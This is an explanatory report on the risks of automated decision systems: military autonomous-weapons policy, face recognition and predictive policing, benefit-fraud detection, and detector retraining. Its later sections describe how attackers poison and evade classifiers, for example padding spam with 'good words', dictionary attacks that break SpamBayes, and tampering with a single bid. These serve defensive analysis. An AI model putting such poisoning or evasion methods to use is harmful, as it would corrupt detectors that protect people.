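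The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that even a US colonel who worked on defences against drones had made this mistake. A draft law that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would be more specific. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of how the weapon selected its targets.

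Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

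The directive requires realistic tests to show that weapons of both kinds work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys. It asks developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, so it does not demand the lowest possible risk. Tests must also show that developers can reprogram AI systems quickly. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator, though a drone that has lost its link can only stop.

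Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. A modified weapon needs new approval if the countermeasures its developers expect differ substantially from those in the earlier review. This rule is sensible, but countermeasures in Ukraine have changed within weeks. At that pace, officials would have to repeat the reviews often, count only large changes as substantial, or use the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

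One exemption from this senior review covers autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise the weapons, and they may select only equipment as targets. An air-defence battery in automatic mode could qualify, although the Patriot shootdowns happened in that kind of defence. It would still have to pass tests and legal review.

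Software that recommends targets to people may fall outside the definition, even if those people approve nearly every recommendation. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without further human action. In July 2026, Just Security published a more modest proposal to tighten the existing definitions. It pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. A change of orders could remove the person from the decision in those cases without any change to the machine.

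Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that supporters liked the 2023 version because it clarified the approval process without adding major new limits on development.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, a military may not notice that an enemy has learned to deceive its system. Officials from four projects said that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's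 principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo rather than the directive. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

### Does autonomy reduce mistakes?

The case for autonomy begins with human weaknesses. A frightened or exhausted soldier can mistake a farmer for an attacker, and a remote pilot who loses video a few seconds before impact can't turn the drone away from a bus. Onboard software can keep checking the target until impact. An uncrewed vehicle can also wait for a better view without putting a crew at risk. In the Moroccan exercise, Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one dangerous task. That would reduce friendly casualties whether or not the robots were better at recognising targets. A person still controlled the machine gun on the robot that CBS News described.

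Opponents of autonomy can accept all of this and still expect more mistakes overall. A thousand drones with the same software share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds one disguise that works can use it against all of them, whereas soldiers make different errors and one may notice what another missed. Software may also lack information that would make a person hesitate, such as that a refugee convoy is due on the same road. When a weapon operates faster than its supervisor can follow, it may repeat a mistake several times before the supervisor stops it.

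General Dagvin Anderson, who commands US forces in Africa, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish" but thought it foolish not to adopt the technology, because adversaries would. Such military competition is a reason to expect autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence about whether they make fewer mistakes than people.

Whether software is easier to deceive than a person probably depends on which task it takes over. If the software only has to follow a tank that a pilot has just marked, the pilot has already had a chance to recognise a decoy or a civilian vehicle. Software that searches for targets itself has to distinguish them from everything else in the area, including objects the enemy put there to deceive it. Accuracy in the first task is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in the second. To compare software with people, a military would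 have to give both the same targets and the same time, and let an opposing team use whatever decoys and disguises it could build.

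## False accusations in policing and benefit-fraud detection

A bank that blocks honest customers' payments may lose those customers, so it has a reason to limit false alarms. People can't easily leave a police force or a benefits agency, and these bodies can do much more than delay a payment. Police can stop or arrest someone a detector has flagged. A benefits agency can cut off that person's income, or demand repayment of years of benefits plus a penalty. The person may then have to prove their innocence with records they had no reason to keep.

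She also had no say in the threshold. Suppose a false lead wastes £50 of an investigator's time and does £2,000 of harm to an innocent person, while a missed suspect costs £5,000. The threshold that minimises the total cost is 29%. If the police leave out the harm to the innocent person, which doesn't appear in their budget, the threshold falls to 1%.

### Live scanning of crowds

British police use face recognition mainly in two ways. In live scanning, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and nearby officers decide whether to stop anyone the software matches. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs police have taken of people in custody. A government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, lists a third use, in which an officer starts a check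 on one person.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) leads the country in live face scanning. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports that 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false, which gives a precision of about 99.5%. The force put its false alarm rate at 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (Metropolitan Police, 2026), a log of each deployment, shows a similar share of false alerts, with 13 confirmed among roughly 2,400 up to early September 2026. Every deployment in the log used a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of about 15,000 to 19,000 entries. The log can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

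A correct alert means only that the software recognised the right person, and fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live scanning, says in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. A false alert can still lead to a stop. In 2024 the cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, and he says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the Met to the High Court, which ruled in April 2026 that the force's use of the cameras was lawful.

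A low false alarm rate doesn't by itself make a deployment worthwhile. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, in which fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces. Police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert. A trial on London's railways had almost the same false alarm rate, with one false match in more than 500,000 faces scanned, but police spent £320,000 on it and face recognition led directly to no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The totals don't show whether few wanted people passed the railway cameras or the cameras missed them.

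Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. If the share was 13.5%, as in London's population at the 2021 census, chance would almost never produce such a result. The Met often scans in districts where the share is above the London average, such as Brixton and Lewisham, but the share would have to be roughly half for the Met's claim to hold. Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the software was at fault, because the more faces from one group a watchlist contains, the more likely a passer-by from that group is to resemble one of them.

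The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which tests measuring equipment for the British government, examined the Met's software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). It found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6, which the Met used at the time and which is less strict than 0.64. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a test of a rival product, found no significant differences at the two strictest of three thresholds. However, false alarms are so rare at strict settings that such tests could miss a real difference.

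### Searches of custody photographs

A database search can wrongly pick out someone who lives in another city and knows nothing about the search until officers knock on the door. Unlike a passer-by, who can show identification on the spot, that person has to remember where they were on a day weeks or months earlier. The database is also about a thousand times larger than the Met's watchlist. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), UK forces and agencies make around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database.

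In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the software that performs these searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how pictures of 401 volunteers were used to search about 180,000 photographs. In some searches the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer (second column below). In the others it did not, so any match was wrong (other columns).

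| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, White women | Wrong match, Black women | Wrong match, White men | Wrong match, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.85** | 97.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.80** | 99.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| **0.75** | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| **0.70** | 99.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% |

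At a threshold of 0.8, the rate of wrong matches for Black women was about a hundred times the rate for White women. At 0.7 it was five times as high, but the gap between the two rates had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. A ratio between groups therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it. The strictest setting removed all the wrong matches, but among people who were in the database, the software failed to find 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people.

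These rates describe searches for people of each group. A wrong match harms someone in the database, usually from the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated which groups the highest-scoring wrong matches would come from, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the wrong matches. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong matches.

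The real false-match rates at each threshold are probably higher, because 19 million photographs contain more lookalikes than 180,000 do. The Home Office has not said which threshold police use, but it says that searches find the right person more than 99% of the time when that person is in the database. In this test, searches reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower.

Police leaders knew about the bias when they chose the current setting. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. The council raised the threshold in late 2024 after seeing early test results, then lowered it within weeks because forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56%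 to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches that point to a suspect. Some of those matches would have been correct and others would have sent officers after innocent people, but a force that measures its number of leads would treat both as losses.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office had received the first findings in March 2024, the policing minister told Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

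The Home Office relies on people to catch wrong facial recognition matches. A trained operator compares the two faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. Official inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third of officers did not know that a match is not legal evidence of identity.

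Inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, and forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025. But Big Brother Watch says face recognition led police to wrongly accuse two people, including Alvi Choudhury, whom they held for nine hours. The lack of official reports isn't very reassuring, because 22 forces sent in no audit of their searches or an incomplete one, and seven had nobody to carry one out, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to give police a new algorithm in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can pause deployments.

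### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-documented wrongful arrests from face recognition come from the United States. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) traced the mistake to a search using a blurry still from the shop's security video. The software returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph. A detective included it in a photo line-up shown to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

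The line-up depended on the face search, so it was not an independent check. The software had searched millions of photographs for faces that resembled the thief. Anyone who compares such a face with five ordinary ones is likely to choose it, even if the thief is somebody else. Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim picked an old photograph of her from a line-up that followed a face search. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant.

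In other cases police didn't make the obvious checks. Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia in 2022, accused of thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In the warrant application, the detective cited a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter. Records later placed Williams's phone miles from the scene.

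MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in the *Washington Post* investigation *Arrested by AI*, counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face searches. They also examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence. Eight is few for a country the size of the United States, but an innocent person may never learn how he became a suspect if police leave the search out of their reports, as they did in Reid's case.

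In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police can no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match followed by a line-up. They need separate evidence linking the person to the crime.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Place-based prediction directs suspicion at a neighbourhood instead of a person. Software uses records of past crimes to forecast where more will happen, and police send patrols there. Officers find offences mainly where they patrol, and their new records go into the next forecast.

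Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but the software would have sent patrols mainly to poorer, largely non-white districts where police had already made many drug arrests. Black residents would have faced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the product.

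Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed the feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and officers find an offence on 10% of patrols in each. The records show 60 past offences in the first district and 40 in the second, perhaps because police used to patrol the first more. The software divides 1,000 patrols in the same proportion. The 600 patrols in the first district find 60 offences and the 400 in the second find 40, so the records now show 120 and 80. The first district still seems to have 60% of the crime, and further patrols will not, on average, correct the mistake.

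Now suppose that patrols in the first district find an offence 11% of the time. The two districts' records grow by 66 and 40, and the first district's share of patrols rises from 60% to 61% and keeps rising, though it would be about 52% if patrols matched crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run almost all patrols go to the district with slightly more crime.

One way to correct for uneven patrolling is to discard some of the new records from heavily patrolled places. With two districts, the software keeps each offence that a patrol finds with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other district. Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the first has 60 recorded offences and the second has 40, so the first gets 60% of the patrols. If patrols then find 60 more offences in the first district and 40 more in the second, the software keeps 24 from each on average.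 The totals become 84 and 64, so the first district's share falls from 60% to 57%, and later rounds bring it closer to 50%. This method discards about half of the new records. It also can't help a district that gets no patrols, which is one reason to send some patrols at random.

Such systems don't necessarily make policing steadily more biased. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so records of these crimes depend much less on patrols than records of drug offences do. In the model by Ensign and colleagues, reports from the public weaken the feedback loop, though they don't always remove it. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, in which an algorithm chose where to patrol on some days and a human analyst chose on others. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly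 between the two. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but both relied on police records and could have been biased.

Victims' reports also miss some crime. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated patrols in Bogotá and found that the software overlooked some high-crime areas because victims there were less likely to report crime. Residents of those areas get too little protection, while people elsewhere get more police attention than the crime there justifies.

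### Two benefit-fraud scandals

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that could accuse a claimant of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these accusations and found that 93% were wrong.

Some of the errors arose because employers reported earnings by quarter and the software could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost her job and then honestly claimed benefit would appear to be earning about $460 a week while claiming. Weekly figures would have fixed this detection fault.

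Such faults led to penalties under the agency's rules. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as proof of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. The deadline for an appeal had often passed by the time she found out.

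Human involvement reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reported that 44% of another 22,589 accusations, in which staff had played some part, were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, criticised the model for treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty also found that staff reviewing high-scoring applications did not know why an application had scored high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

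Much of the harm would have occurred even with a fairer and more accurate model. Suppose a parent received €10,000 towards childcare and failed to pay €500 of her own share. A detector that flagged her would have been correct, but the authority would then have demanded the whole €10,000 back, under a reading of the law that the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they would also have refused her an affordable repayment plan.

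Some cases began without the model, because officials sometimes investigated all the parents who used a particular childminding agency. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage the model caused. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges, and the government resigned a month later.

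### Do offenders adapt?

There is surprisingly little evidence about how real offenders respond to these systems.

A wanted person could avoid live facial recognition cameras by turning back at the warning signs or covering their face. If wanted people had learned to stay away from North End, a Croydon shopping street that the Met scans more often than anywhere else, the rate of alerts there should have fallen. According to the Met's log, it rose from 6.6 per 10,000 faces in January 2026 to 7.3 in August, with 17 deployments in the months between. This is only a rough test, because the watchlist changes constantly and had grown by about 6%, and nobody counts the people who turn back.

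Burglars and drug dealers might move when police patrol one area more heavily. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on patrols at crime hot spots and found that crime in nearby streets was more likely to fall than to rise. Most of these patrols didn't follow software forecasts, and the review can't rule out that offenders moved further away or switched to other crimes.

Organised benefit fraud is a clearer example of adaptation. In 2013 Dutch journalists revealed that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The gangs exploited the authority's practice of paying in advance and checking later. The outcry added to political pressure for a crackdown, which then hit parents who had nothing to do with the gangs.

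A detector that flags inconsistencies may catch honest people more easily than organised criminals. A gang that invents a claim can make all its documents agree, while an honest worker or parent often has a missing receipt or a date that doesn't match. The size of this effect is unknown because agencies rarely publish what their systems check for or how fraudsters respond.

### What the EU AI Act requires

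The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many of these uses. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. Searches of recorded images are legal but count as high-risk. The Act also bans predictions that a particular person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.

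Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Developers must take appropriate measures against poisoning and evasion. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs, as in the patrol loop. Software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring, however, excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties usually won't apply to a bank's card-fraud detector. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

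The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

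## Keeping a detector current without being misled

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to stay accurate for as long as they are in use, and banks and antivirus companies have commercial reasons to want the same. Their main method is retraining. A team collects recent cases, labels each one as harmful or harmless, trains a new version of the detector, tests it and deploys it. An opponent can gain something at every step:

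| Step | What the team does | How an opponent can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Collect** | Stores recent payments, files or messages | He sends cases designed to end up in the training data |
| **Label** | Finds out which cases were harmful | He steals until the first reports arrive, or takes amounts too small for victims to notice |
| **Retrain** | Fits the detector to the new labels | He shifts its idea of normal behaviour a little each time |
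| **Test** | Counts errors on cases kept out of training | His new trick is missing from the test, so a detector that overlooks it still passes |
| **Deploy** | Replaces the old version | He retries old tricks in case the new version has forgotten them |

*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) describes repeated retraining as the usual but weak response to evasion, because opponents adapt quickly and labelling enough new cases is slow and expensive.

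### Labels that arrive late

A bank may not learn of a fraudulent card payment until the cardholder sees it on her statement and disputes it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay on a real card system. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days.

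Some disputes take much longer. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes leaving a gap of 60 days between the newest training data and the present. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies often judge a fraud model over 120 days or more. A team that doesn't wait will label recent frauds as honest payments because nobody has complained yet, which trains the detector to let more fraud through.

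Malware labels also arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes an analysis in which antivirus scanners took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections. Researchers who test a detector years later have the corrected labels and can easily forget that its owner would not have had them at the time. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that training on these corrected labels raised the measured detection rate from 72% to 91%, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

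Banks can get some labels faster from their own investigators, who check a few of the riskiest payments each day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines a model trained on the investigators' labels with one trained on the slower labels. The first model can respond to a new kind of fraud within days, but only if the system already rated some of those payments risky enough to check.

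### Cases that never get a label

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that label delays unrelated to a detector's decisions only make its measured performance out of date. The measurement becomes biased when the decisions determine which labels arrive. For example, if a bank blocks a payment, no money moves, so nobody disputes the payment and the bank never learns whether the customer was honest.

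Manapat describes a team that retrained a fraud model after a year, with the same method and the same amount of data, and got a much worse one. The old model had blocked the obvious frauds, so they were missing from the data that the new one learned from. He agrees with the common guess that fraudsters adapt, but says this was not the reason for such a large decline.

The team could instead label every blocked payment as fraud. Each false alarm would then enter the training data as fraud, and the next version would learn to repeat the mistake. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud detector that learned this way. As wrong labels built up, the gap between the false alarm rates for older and younger people tended to widen, even after a correction meant to close it. Police patrol records can reinforce themselves in much the same way.

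Investigations have the same gap. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Suppose an insurer's model gives theft claims a 10% chance of being fraudulent and windscreen claims 1%, so the insurer investigates only theft claims. If fraudsters switch to windscreen claims, the insurer's records will never show it.

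The researchers instead propose choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. If the insurer receives equal numbers of both kinds and investigates 100 claims a month, about nine will now be for windscreens. If 10% of windscreen claims have become fraudulent, the insurer has a 61% chance of finding at least one in the first month. In the researchers' simulations, the random method learned the true pattern of fraud, while the usual method could stay wrong however many claims the insurer investigated. The drawback is that investigators spend some of their time on claims that are probably honest, which also inconveniences the claimants.

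### Letting some fraud through on purpose

A payment company can estimate how many of the payments it blocks are fraudulent by letting a small random sample through. Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each sampled payment represents 20 high-scoring ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and the detector's precision is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so the detector recognises about 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, a detection rate of 89%. When the company trains the next version, it counts each sampled payment 20 times to make up for those it blocked.

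The company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. At €100 each, they would cost €400,000. In return, it gets reliable labels, and 1,000 honest customers make payments it would otherwise have refused.

A payment company can reduce the cost of letting through some payments it would normally block by choosing more that score just above the threshold, where the detector is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But a payment that had only a one in 10,000 chance of getting through has to count 10,000 times in the company's estimates. Manapat's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period he was measuring.

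A thief can also exploit the sample by retrying a refused card. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give him a better than even chance that at least one will. Manapat recommends making a single random decision for a whole checkout session because repeated attempts by one person are not statistically independent. This rule also makes retrying less useful.

This remedy suits losses that a company can afford. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, says that online businesses commonly use such samples but that they are expensive. An antivirus company has a better option because it keeps the files it blocks and can examine them safely.

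### Testing on apps from the future

A team that has its labels still has to test the new version fairly. Many researchers pool apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets. Because malware comes in families of closely related programs, a random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set. But a detector in real use has to deal with families that emerged after its training.

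Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two detectors. DREBIN is the design that Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded with borrowed code, and MaMaDroid classifies apps by the order in which they call Android's built-in functions. For the time-ordered test, they trained each detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following two years. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

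| Detector | F1, random test | F1, time-ordered test | Precision, time-ordered | Detection rate, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DREBIN** | 0.91 | 0.58 | 75% | 48% |
| **MaMaDroid** | 0.83 | 0.32 | 77% | 20% |

The detectors mostly failed by missing malware. An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide this decline completely. When 90% of the apps in both the training and test data were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even in the time-ordered test.

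Monthly retraining recovered much of the loss, and it did not require a label for every app. The researchers chose which apps to label by picking those DREBIN classified with the least confidence. Labelling 1% of the new apps, or 709 over two years, raised its F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 5% raised it to 0.78, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. By one estimate, an average company can review 80 apps a day by hand, so these three options would take about nine, 45 and 900 days of work. *DRMD* (2025) estimates that Google's app store may receive up to 10,000 apps a day. An opponent can evade this method, however, by disguising an app so well that the detector confidently scores it as harmless, because that app won't be selected for labelling.

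In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) covered a much longer period, collecting 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained six detectors on the 2013 apps, using features that can be read without running the app. The detectors' average F1 was about 0.9 on apps from 2014, 0.4 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.3 on those from 2018 onwards, with large differences between years.

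Part of this loss may come from an outdated threshold. For one of the six detectors, F1 fell from 0.92 on the 2014 apps to 0.36 on those from 2018 onwards, but the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.98 to 0.84, which means the detector still tended to score malware higher than harmless apps.

Kamol and colleagues also tried two methods of updating a detector. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better method reached F1 scores of 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71 in the same three periods, while the other reached 0.92, 0.52 and 0.21. Regular retraining therefore helps a great deal if the method is good, but it did not stop the decline. The collection contains a larger share of malware than many real systems see, so these scores may overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice.

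*Moirae* (2026) instead uses AI agents to interpret what an app does when it runs. Without any training on older apps, the system kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector fell from 92% to 62%. However, if the agents' underlying models were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described some of this malware. This would give the agents the same unfair advantage that a detector gets from a random test.

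### Natural drift or deliberate evasion?

A falling detection rate does not by itself show that opponents have adapted. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, probably because developers had adopted new tools and Android functions. Their measure doesn't show how many errors each change caused, but it suggests that much of the decline would have happened even if malware authors had never studied a detector.

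The speed of a change is one clue to whether thieves caused it. According to Tax and colleagues, a new version of a website changes the data suddenly, while fraud tends to change gradually, as thieves do more of what works and less of what fails. This clue is unreliable because companies often try a new page on a few customers first, which makes a natural change look gradual too. An update to another detector can also change the data. If a website gets better at catching thieves when they log in, those who reach the payment page will be different from before.

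A change is better evidence of evasion if it follows the detector's decisions. After a bank starts holding transfers above €5,000, a sudden increase in transfers of €4,900 is suspicious, since honest customers have no particular reason to choose that amount. A bank could also use a new detector for a random half of its customers. Christmas shopping would affect both halves alike, but a trick that works only against the new detector should become more common in the half where it is used. The bank would still have to wait for fraud reports to see this clearly.

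Without labels, monitoring can only detect changes in the payments themselves. This works poorly against a thief whose payments imitate those of genuine customers. Some software estimates a detector's accuracy from how confident its scores are, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates are usually too optimistic when the meaning of the data has changed.

### Poisoning a spam filter

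Spam filters are the clearest example of how an opponent can turn retraining against a detector. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek call the familiar trick of padding spam with words typical of legitimate email to get it delivered a "good word attack".

The same words can do different damage if the recipient marks the message as spam and the filter learns from it. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10% of a company's honest mail and 1% of its spam. The word is ten times as common in honest mail, so the filter uses it as good evidence that a message is honest. If spammers add it to a fifth of their messages, it appears in about 21% of spam. After retraining, the filter uses the word as evidence of spam and is more likely to block meeting invitations.

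Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the second test, this meant that the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 6% to 16%. The researchers suggested ignoring common words, or giving less weight to any word that a spammer could guess the recipient uses.

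Lowd and Meek found, more reassuringly, that retraining restored their filters' ability to catch good-word spam, even when the new training data contained such messages. The attacker's aim may explain part of the difference, since a spammer who wants his advertisement delivered needs to add only some well-chosen words, while one who wants to break the filter can send a whole dictionary.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the dictionary attack that made SpamBayes useless when the attacker controlled 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker can block one particular email. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the client spam that contains its rival's name and the words it expects in the rival's bid. After training on that spam, the filter may treat the real bid as spam.

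One defence trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter worse at sorting mail with known labels. This works well against dictionary attacks, which distort the scores of nearly all mail. It doesn't work against the attack on a single bid, because the harm appears only when that bid arrives. A second defence resets the threshold after each retraining. A dictionary attack raises the scores of honest mail and spam together, so a higher threshold can still separate them to some extent.

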